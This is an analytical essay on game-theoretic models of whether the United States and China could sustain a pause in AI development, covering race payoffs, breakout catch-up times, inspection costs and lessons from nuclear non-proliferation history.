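The leader does better by pausing, whether the follower pauses or races. It will probably win anyway, and racing would attach a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe to a victory that pausing would make safe. The follower does better by racing in either case. If the leader pauses, racing raises the follower's payoff from 0.12 to 0.21, because the better chance of winning outweighs the added risk. The only stable outcome is that the leader pauses and the follower races.

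The leader's restraint still lowers the chance of a catastrophe, from 15 per cent if both race to about 6 per cent (38 per cent of 15 per cent) if only the follower does. But it also makes the leader much more likely to lose, and few governments would accept that for long.

With a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses and the follower races for any harm from lost control between 1.35 and 3.56. Above 3.56, both pause. If the harm is 2, the follower also pauses once losing the race without a loss of control is worth at least 0.34 to it instead of 0, which is an argument for plans such as O'Keefe's to share the benefits of AI.

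These results are sensitive to the assumed 15 per cent, which sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it in the model. At 5 per cent, the follower would keep racing until the harm from lost control reached 5.93 times the value of a safe win. A follower that believes racing is fairly safe might therefore not stop even if it considers a catastrophe four or five times as bad as a safe win is good.

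The formulas also treat a "pausing" state as one that keeps developing AI, but more slowly and with complete safety. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence. The game therefore fits a shared safety standard better than it fits MIRI's proposal, under which nobody would build superintelligence. Under a real moratorium, the leader in this example would give up an 88 per cent chance of a safe win, so it would need a stronger reason to sign than the table suggests.

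Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards a pause because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite opinion polls, open letters and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Most of the polls are American and show little about how China's leaders see the danger. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

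### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about deterrence. He models a race that is already under way, in which the winner takes nearly everything and each side expects that if it waits, the other will deploy its system.

For example, a state might believe that whoever deploys first has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the state values the catastrophe at −2, deploying first is worth 0.55 on average and letting the rival go first is worth −0.30. If it values the catastrophe at −100, the averages are −14.15 and −15. Deploying first is better by 0.85 in both cases. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this difference because its probability is the same whoever deploys first.

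Tan defines a "suicide region" as the conditions under which states deploy AI even though they expect to lose by doing so, and finds that it grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. He proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and guaranteeing the loser of the race a share of the prize. Liability would be hard to impose on a superpower, so sharing the prize seems more useful between the United States and China.

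The models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about what restraint achieves. In Roussel's game, a state that pauses may still win, and because it is careful, its win prevents a catastrophe, whereas in Tan's, pausing only lets the other side cause one. Tan notes that in a RAND Corporation model of states that have not yet started racing, fear of a catastrophe can produce stable cooperation. If these models are right, an agreement is easier to reach before each government decides that the other will go ahead regardless.

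### Paying the follower in knowledge

In the worked example from Roussel's model, the leader would gain 0.37 if the follower paused, while the follower would lose only 0.09. The leader could compensate the follower and still come out ahead, but a cash payment may not work. The follower could take a single large payment and then race anyway. If the leader paid in instalments, it could stop paying once it was so far ahead that the follower was no longer a threat. A follower that foresaw this would refuse the deal.

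Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a bargain in which the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology. The shared knowledge keeps the follower able to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain. Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

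When being first is very valuable, Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. For example, suppose the prize is worth 100 points and the follower must give up 10 to race. With a 20 per cent chance of winning, the follower expects a net gain of 10 points from racing. Suppose also that shared knowledge would be worth 20 points to the follower and reduce the leader's advantage by 15. The follower then accepts the deal, and the leader benefits from offering it because it would lose 20 points on average in a race.

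With these numbers, the bargain works only if the follower's chance of winning is between 15 and 30 per cent. At 40 per cent, the follower would expect to gain 30 points by racing and would turn down the offer. At 5 per cent, the leader would lose only 5 points on average in a race, so it would not give up 15 to prevent one.

For such a bargain, the leader needs to offer knowledge that is valuable to the follower but doesn't help it much with the forbidden technology. The leader might share ways of testing models for dangerous behaviour, or specialised systems for medicine and energy. Methods for training better general-purpose models would be more valuable, but they are also the methods a follower would use to build superintelligence. Chinese companies already get some of the leader's knowledge through publications and distillation. This leaves the leader with less to offer, so it would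 first have to protect what it planned to trade.

### Pacing as safety research advances

The races discussed so far end when someone wins. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead study two AI companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and both companies are safe as long as the more capable one stays within what that research can handle. If it goes beyond that limit, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

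If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, restraint is stable and they do not race without limit. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, as in a trust game. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but the companies may race even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can develop AI.

In this model, a follower racing while the leader waits leads to an agreement. The leader moves a certain distance beyond the safety limit and stops, while the follower continues at full speed. If the follower is six months of work behind, it catches up after six months unless safety research reaches the leader's level first. Once the companies are even and close enough to the limit, both wait for safety research and then advance at its pace.

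The same behaviour is a problem in Roussel's game because the follower might win and keep the whole prize. Fudenberg and Koh's game has no final prize, and a company earns more when its model is better than its rival's. The danger in their game depends only on the most capable model, so the follower can catch up without adding to it. Letting a real state catch up would be much riskier, because it might not stop when it drew level.

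Restraint is harder if the companies can conceal new models for a time, because a company that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about the teams' capabilities could increase risk, but in their model each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the others. Openness is more useful when players can respond to each other's moves, as the parties to an agreement could.

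### A follower that expects to lose

A state that is losing a race can also attack its rival's project. Katzke and Futerman expect a nuclear-armed state that is behind to consider this if it believes that superintelligence would leave it defenceless. It could attack data centres with cyber or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly attacked the leader.

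For example, a follower might lose 50 points if the leader wins, while an attack might carry a 30 per cent chance of a war in which the follower loses 100. It therefore expects to lose 30 points by attacking. If it has an even chance of winning the race, it expects to lose only 25 points by continuing, so it keeps racing. If it is 95 per cent sure that it will lose the race, it expects to lose 47.5 points by continuing, and attacking becomes the better choice.

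This complicates the case for openness. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a follower that knows it is far behind takes fewer risks, but in their model the follower can only compete. A follower that could also attack might do so once published tests or steady progress made it look certain to lose. Secrecy might not protect the leader either, because a large project is hard to hide. Delaney suggests that stealing the leader's technology could make an attack unnecessary, but the leader would then lose the advantage it was racing for.

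### Assumptions about states, the prize and beliefs

Most of these models have two players, each with a single set of goals. Real governments are more divided. A president facing an election may want quick economic growth from AI even if a slowdown would be better for the country in the long run, and AI companies have their own reasons to continue. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that adding more states would make restraint harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both halted, another developer would overtake them within a couple of years, which supports that expectation.

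The value of coming first matters at least as much. In the worked example, the follower races because losing is worth nothing to it. If the value of coming first were 0.3 instead of 1, the follower would pause whenever the harm from lost control was above 0.37. Chinese policy documents suggest that the government mainly wants AI to be widely used, which would put the value closer to 0.3. It would move towards 1 if Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence would let the United States dominate them.

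Roussel's game also gives both states the same view of how bad a catastrophe would be. Two equally capable states might instead rate the harm at 4 and 1. The state that says 1 is below the boundary of 1.59, so it races whatever the other does. The state that says 4 would join a mutual pause, but it also races once it knows that its rival will. Inspectors could not solve this, because the states already predict each other's behaviour correctly. The more worried state would have to convince its rival of the danger or offer it something in return for pausing.

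These models show the conditions under which states would hold back, not how likely an agreement is. The boundary of 3.56 in the example with an unequal gap is exact, but nobody knows whether China's leaders would put the harm from a catastrophe at 2 or at 5. Both their view and the capability gap could also change while an agreement was in force. In Roussel's model, states choose only once, whereas Gan models an agreement over time as both sides' compute grows.

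## A model of how long an agreement can hold

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled how long two rival states could keep a pause in AI development before cheating became too tempting. His test case is Plan A from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. He finds that a pause gets harder to maintain even if both states comply, because both keep adding chips that could help a secret project overtake the other side sooner.

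In his main example, an agreement can last until month 18.9. That date depends on values he chose, but the calculation is short enough to redo with different values.

### Own research and diffusion

Each month, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of progress, *a*, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, *G*. The follower's monthly progress is therefore *a* + δ*G*.

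Suppose the leader is 60 points ahead on some scale of capability and both states advance 10 points a month, which puts the follower six months behind. The follower's own research supplies 2 points a month and diffusion supplies 8, so δ is 8/60, or 13.3 per cent. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy each month:

| Months after the leader stops | Gap | Monthly progress from own research | Monthly progress from diffusion |
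|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 35.3 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 18.7 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 7.6 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.0 |

The catch-up time follows from a small trick. The gap shrinks at the rate *a* + δ*G*, which equals δ × (*G* + *a*/δ). The sum *G* + *a*/δ therefore shrinks at the constant rate δ, like a radioactive substance. When the gap reaches zero, only *a*/δ is left. The time this takes is

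*T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, *a*/δ is 15, so the sum has to fall from 75 to 15, a factor of five. That takes ln 5 / 0.133, or about 12 months.

The twelve months are an input to the model. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Nobody has measured how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, but Gan calculated the share that those two guesses imply. It is about 80 per cent with a lag of six months, 58 per cent with eight, and 94 per cent with four.

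The same equation applies if the leader slows down without stopping. If the leader advanced 3 points a month, the gap would settle at 7.5 points, where the follower would also gain 3 points a month, 2 from research and 1 from diffusion. The leader would stay ahead, but if it then had to stop, the follower would catch up in only three months. If the leader advanced less than 2 points a month, the follower would eventually overtake it.

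A rule that slows only the leader can therefore increase the danger. In one of Gan's simulations, a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. The ceiling delays the leader at the most dangerous stage and gives a less careful follower time to catch up at that stage.

### More chips, less time

Under a mutual pause, neither state advances and the gap stays at 60 points. But Gan assumes that both keep buying chips and double their compute every six months. He also assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so the follower's potential research speed doubles every year.

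If the follower broke out after one year, its own research would add 4 points a month instead of 2. Then *a*/δ would be 30, the sum would have to fall from 90 to 30, and catching up would take 8.2 months. If it broke out after two years, its own research would add 8 points a month, and catching up would take 5.2 months.

Gan's full version gives 8.61 and 5.74 months. It uses the takeoff model from his companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The takeoff begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed it takes 18 months, with AI speeding up research as it improves. In Gan's example, both states pause at the start of the takeoff.

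The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the other side needs to restart its own programme. A fixed deadline for inspectors to detect a breakout can become too late as the window shrinks. Detection ten months after a breakout begins is soon enough if the breakout starts at the beginning of the pause. If it starts a year into the pause, the follower would already have been ahead for more than a month when inspectors found it.

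### What each state gains by keeping the agreement

Gan gives both states the same payoffs. Survival is worth 1 and full control of the resulting technology is worth 4. If both states pause or both develop AI, each expects half the control. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither develops AI, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

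| What a state and its rival do | Calculation | Payoff to the state |
|---|---|---|
| It advances, the rival waits | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits, the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both states race. Inspections may catch a state that cheats. The other state then resumes racing, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6, so the cheating state gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

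Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a breakout in time. Cheating is worth 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*), which equals the 2.5 from complying when *p* is 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. A one-in-three chance of timely detection is therefore enough to deter a state with these payoffs.

The amount of monitoring this requires depends on the response window. Let *m* be the average number of times per month that inspectors would discover a breakout in progress. The chance that they miss it throughout a window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). For that chance to be no more than 68 per cent, *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average. If the window is half as long, the states need twice as much monitoring.

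Each state gains 1.5 by cooperating (2.5 rather than 1.0) and will not pay more than that for inspections. Gan sets the price at 27 per unit of *m*, so the most either state would buy is 1.5/27, or 0.056. That deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months, which he calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
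|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 in the model, which makes the agreement slightly better than a race at month 18 and clearly worse at month 24. The two are worth the same at month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the states would rather race than accept the inspections this would require.

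### What moves the date

Gan varied the inputs one at a time:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
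| The leader would have 55% of the control after a race | 10.8 |
| The full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 19.1 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

At half the price, the critical window is 3.45 months. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, and from month 31.8 a secret project would no longer have time to overtake before then.

Each month of delay in restarting shortens the time an agreement can hold by about four months. This matters for proposals to build an agreement's limits into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a state might secretly prepare ways around the restrictions, while the honest side would still have to learn how to unlock its own chips after discovering the breach.

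Shared safety research helps by making the pause safer and so more valuable, but the size of the benefit is doubtful. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the chance of catastrophe in a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. He then applies that proportion to the 10 per cent chance assumed in the game, reducing it to 6.8. Each percentage point cut from the risk adds about two months to the agreement, so the 3.2 points add more than six. The simulated cut of 0.7 points would add only about a month and a half.

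With as much compute as the leader, a follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything, because it could repeat the leader's recent work with more chips than the leader had at the time. At Gan's main price, the states would never sign. At half that price, they could sign, but by his formula the agreement would hold for only about five months.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much compute as China. Gan's main example assumes a much weaker follower, whose own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's speed. Under his rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute, that follower would have 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. A state with a ninth of the leader's compute would do research at a third of the leader's speed.

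Gan also modelled followers that are still six months behind but do more of their own research. If they do research at 27 per cent of the leader's speed, the agreement lasts until month 8.0, and at 42 per cent it lasts until month 2.5. If Chinese developers use their compute about as well as American ones and put a similar share of it into research, an agreement with China would last until some point between these two months, well before month 18.9.

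This makes the dispute over how much Chinese developers rely on distillation important for a treaty. If China depends heavily on copying, the United States could pause for longer without losing its lead. Blocking distillation would then lengthen the response window. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion raises the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. But if China has kept pace mostly through its own work, the window is already short, and blocking distillation would add little.

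### The payoffs are guesses

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values of 1 for survival and 4 for control. The game's risks are also much milder than those in his simulations, where the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent in a race and 2.3 per cent with a 36-month mutual pause.

A more dangerous race makes the threat to restart it less believable, which can keep an agreement from holding. If the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent, racing is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2, while waiting is worth at least 0. The honest state would do better to let the cheat go ahead, and a cheat that knew this would not fear discovery. In Gan's calculation, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, so an agreement could hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In his milder scenario, where a race has a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe,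 the states gain so little from a pause that it holds for only 0.1 months, or 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

His 2.3 per cent also depends on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone once the first state finishes building its system. For a 24-month mutual pause, he gets a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe with that assumption and 79 per cent if the follower keeps building until its own system is finished.

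Governments might also want far more certainty than the minimum level of monitoring provides, since a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A legislature asked to ratify a treaty would probably want a detection rate closer to 90 per cent than to 32. Reaching 90 per cent at the start of the pause would require an *m* of 0.19, which costs 5.2, more than three times what either state gains from the agreement. Monitoring would have to cost less than a third of Gan's price for the agreement to be worth that much monitoring.

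### Whether a breakout would win

Gan assigns a payoff of 3.2 to a state whose breakout succeeds, and he counts the follower's breakout as a success if it passes the paused leader. In his simulation, however, passing the leader does not win the race. If the follower breaks out at the start and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower gets ahead but then has nothing left to copy and must rely on its own slow research. The leader restarts and still finishes first, in month 39.6.

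The 18.9-month figure therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use a better model to attack the leader's computer networks. If the prize goes to whoever finishes first, a follower like the one in the example has little reason to cheat.

The follower would then have more to fear from the leader. Gan simply sets the leader's response window, the time in which the follower must catch a secret project by the leader, at 12 months, although the leader's compute also grows during the pause. If the leader can win by secretly making as much progress as it would in the first 12 months of a full-speed takeoff, the leader's window also shrinks, and the agreement ends at month 12.4. If the leader has to complete the whole takeoff, its window falls to 6.89 months at month 22.8. Under either assumption, China would need inspections in the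 United States at least as much as the United States would need them in China.

The follower also gains less from cooperating when the leader has better prospects in a race, because the agreement preserves the follower's inferior position. Gan assumes that a race would leave each side with half the control. With a 60–40 split in the leader's favour, the agreement lasts only until month 2.9. A longer lead gives the leader more time to respond, but it may also give the follower more reason to cheat, and the model does not connect these two effects.

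### A smaller secret project

Gan is probably too pessimistic in assuming that a follower that breaks out can secretly run its entire normal programme. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, gives a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese secret project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute.

If China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, the secret project would have a twentieth of China's supply. By the square-root rule, it would do research at 22 per cent of the speed in Gan's example. Because research speed doubles every year, this would set the project back 26 months. The response window would not fall to 6.89 months until about month 45, after a 36-month pause had ended. Limiting how much compute a state can hide could therefore extend an agreement more than a 50 per cent cut in monitoring costs would.

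### Inspections and leaks

Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes, but inspectors may also reveal secrets. He cites work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can endanger a state's security.

Plan A would make nearly all AI research public. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that 38 per cent of progress in capabilities would then leak to secret projects in usable form, compared with 7 per cent if inspectors worked in isolation and reported almost nothing. If leaks raised δ from 13.3 to 20 per cent in the 60-point example, the follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to under 10, and the states would need nearly a quarter more monitoring to deter cheating. More inspections could therefore undo some of the deterrence they add, unless they were designed to leak little.

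### Expecting the other side to cheat

Even when monitoring is cheap and the window is long, mutual racing is still a stable outcome in Gan's game. A state that expects its rival to break out does better by breaking out too, because waiting might leave it with a payoff of 0.6. Good inspections turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, so signing the agreement would not be enough if either government believed the other had already decided to cheat.

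### Chips that pile up during a pause

Forethought, a research group, used different reasoning to reach a similar conclusion about growing compute. Its *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a plan in which total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes a takeoff about five times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year without that growth would last about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and could be over in a day if it collapsed in 2040.

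During the pause, however, Plan A's compute would grow more slowly than Gan assumes. He assumes that compute quadruples every year, while the figures Forethought quotes for 2034 to 2040 imply multiplying by between 1.3 and 2 each year. In Gan's example, the agreement ends when the follower's potential research speed has tripled. At the slower rates, that would take between about three and nine and a half years, with nearly five in the middle of the range. A five-year pause is therefore close to the limit.

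The plan would shorten that time by raising China's share of the world's compute and by putting the pause at the end of the takeoff. Gan assumes that by then the same chips produce research ten times as fast as at the beginning.

Forethought leans towards freezing chip production and allowing slow progress in software instead. If compute stopped growing in Gan's model, the catch-up time would stay at its initial level. But new methods leak more easily than chips, and Forethought is unsure which approach is safer.

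Another proposal is to set the response time first and adjust the limits to preserve it. *AI breakout time* recommends pausing at a point where a rogue developer would need an estimated two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities, so that the actual time is at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong. If a better method leaked, the parties would lower the limit on chips or destroy the weights of their newest models.

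Chip limits alone would have to be severe to double the follower's catch-up time. In the 60-point example, if compute did not grow, raising that time from 12 months to 24 would require cutting the follower's own research from 2 points a month to 0.34. By the square-root rule, the follower could keep only about 3 per cent of its compute.

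## What happened with nuclear weapons and other controlled technologies

Most proposals for an AI agreement draw on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so nuclear weapons deserve the closest look. Agreements on battleships, biological weapons, computers and refrigerants worked differently and are in some respects better guides to AI.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build its own. He was counting on a shortage of uranium, because the United States and Britain had bought up most of the known high-grade ore. But some of the project's scientists guessed in the Franck Report of June 1945 that other countries could overcome the American head start in three or four years.

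In July 1948 the CIA named mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. It repeated this estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

The Soviet Union found enough uranium ore in Central Asia and the parts of Europe it occupied. Its spies also obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, which it copied for its first bomb. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one or two years, so without it the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four.

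Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, assumed that the Soviet Union would remain short of uranium, but it wanted the material badly enough to mine poorer ore at greater expense. Advocates of chip controls could make the same mistake, although advanced chips are much harder to replace than high-grade ore.

Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union abandoned secrecy in the 1950s and shared nuclear technology with allies such as France and China. They soon worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which placed safeguards on such sharing. If the United States and China compete for allies by offering them chips and models, they could also speed up the spread of AI before they agree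 to limit it.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and its most dangerous nuclear plants. The committee had rejected the simpler idea of letting states run their own plants under inspection, unanimously concluding that "there is no prospect of security" in such a system (quoted in Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, 2024). Its reasons were political as well as technical, because the states running the plants would still be rivals.

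Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy all bombs first and settle the controls later.

Both Baruch's plan and the Soviet counterproposal would have left one side exposed if the agreement collapsed halfway. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to stop its project and open its mines while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet proposal required the United States to destroy its bombs without any means of checking for a secret Soviet project. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

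Anthropic argues that talks on AI safety have the best prospects when the American lead is large. In 1946 the United States was the only state with the bomb, and talks on controlling it still failed, probably in part because the Soviet Union expected to catch up. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and might not have accepted any plan that stopped it. The failure is a reason to doubt that a large lead is enough, though a single case with Stalin on the other side doesn't refute Anthropic's argument.

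### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. More than thirty states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons.

The difference between 25 and nine does not measure what the NPT achieved, because Kennedy was describing a danger and many states had other reasons not to build a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) points out that states could do without one if they were certain their superpower ally would protect them. The equivalent for AI would be guaranteed access to the leader's best models, and the American order of June 2026 made such a guarantee harder to believe.

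Under the NPT, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons. They promised not to help others acquire them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and the treaty confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), most countries felt that the five did not intend to disarm, which made these countries less willing to meet their own obligations or strengthen the rules.

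IAEA inspectors check that no nuclear material has gone missing. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. If a state diverts that much in a form it could use almost immediately, they aim to detect it within a month. They allow a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing. The IAEA can keep these deadlines fixed because the physics of making a bomb changes very little, unlike AI methods.

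At first, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked the sites that states had declared. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme until the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it.

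A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2005 that a member could legally acquire the technology to come very close to a bomb and then leave without penalty. An AI agreement that let members build large data centres for permitted uses would have the same weakness if they could withdraw and keep the chips.

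### South Africa, Libya, North Korea and Iran

South Africa built six nuclear bombs while it was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1977 the Soviet Union noticed preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert and told the United States, and both pressed South Africa to stop. The government dismantled the bombs around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991. By then, Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, and apartheid was ending. Outside pressure had helped keep the weapons hidden and untested, but the government gave them up only when it no longer saw much need for them.

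Libya joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but violated it by buying centrifuge parts for a weapons programme from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In December 2003, two months after Western governments intercepted a shipment, Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in return for better relations. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's government said the case showed why it should keep its weapons. A state that renounces frontier AI could likewise worry that others will treat it worse once it has given up its bargaining power.

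North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other states therefore had fourteen years' warning, but North Korea could have shelled Seoul in any war, and nobody was willing to attack. A long response window is useful only if the other parties have a response they would carry out.

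Iran stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but built enrichment facilities without declaring them in time. In 2015 it accepted limits designed to lengthen the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 deal in 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran later enriched uranium well beyond the agreed level. American and Israeli forces have since attacked nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. States that are behind in AI and considering an agreement would have to worry about the leading state's compliance as well as their own.

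### Why the superpowers enforced the treaty together

Scholars used to explain the NPT either as a grand bargain, which states joined because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the two explanations. Some states want nuclear weapons whatever the others do, so a purely voluntary bargain fails, but coercing every capable state would take too many resources.

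Suppose 30 states could build a bomb, and preventing proliferation is worth 100 points to the superpowers, who lose 10 points for each state they coerce. They would lose 300 points by coercing all 30, more than prevention is worth. If 25 states join willingly, the superpowers lose only 50 points by coercing the other five.

The superpowers also had to act together, partly to share the burden and partly so that neither could exploit the other's efforts. For example, the United States eased its pressure on Pakistan's nuclear programme after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when it needed Pakistan as an ally. Defence Secretary Harold Brown said of the American objections that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

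Coe and Vaynman tested the theory with data on how the superpowers reacted when states did not join the NPT or broke its rules, and they conclude that the treaty substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers began to cooperate because newly nuclear allies, France and China, had become troublesome. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that Soviet worries about West Germany and the new ability of Soviet missiles to reach the United States mattered more. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, likewise describes arms control as a tool the superpowers used against challenges to their joint dominance.

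These explanations suggest different paths to an AI agreement. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the United States and China might cooperate after a third state used advanced AI in ways that alarmed them both. If Nuti is right, American leaders would first have to feel as vulnerable to Chinese AI as they once did to Soviet missiles. Julia Macdonald asks in the same forum whether China will share the Soviet Union's interest in working with the United States against proliferation. China does not seem to share that interest in AI yet, since its companies still publish the weights of models close to the frontier.

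### Inspections can help an attacker

Inspectors who check for cheating on an arms agreement may also learn things that would help their government in a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the inspected state becomes easy to attack.

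In one model, a state can arm secretly, and another state offers it a reward for not doing so. Suppose the first state loses 1 point each time it tries to arm and has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth 50 points. It then gains 4 points per attempt on average (0.1 × 50 − 1). The other state withdraws a reward worth 10 points if it detects the attempt or if the weapon appears, so the chance of losing the reward has to be 40 per cent to cancel out the gain. Successful attempts account for 10 percentage points of that chance. Inspectors have to supply the other 30 by catching one-third of the unsuccessful attempts (0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3).

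If an attempt had a 20 per cent chance of success, it would be worth 9 points, and inspectors would have to catch 88 per cent of the unsuccessful ones. Suppose that inspections good enough to catch more than 60 per cent would also make an attack worthwhile for the other side. An agreement is then possible with the slower technology but not with the faster one, even though the weapon is equally valuable in both cases. This makes an agreement on AI harder to reach, because a secret project might advance quickly.

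Coe and Vaynman examined three periods, including the years after the Gulf War. In those years, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that had hidden his weapons programmes and was also responsible for his personal safety. The CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show that he and his officials feared the inspections would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

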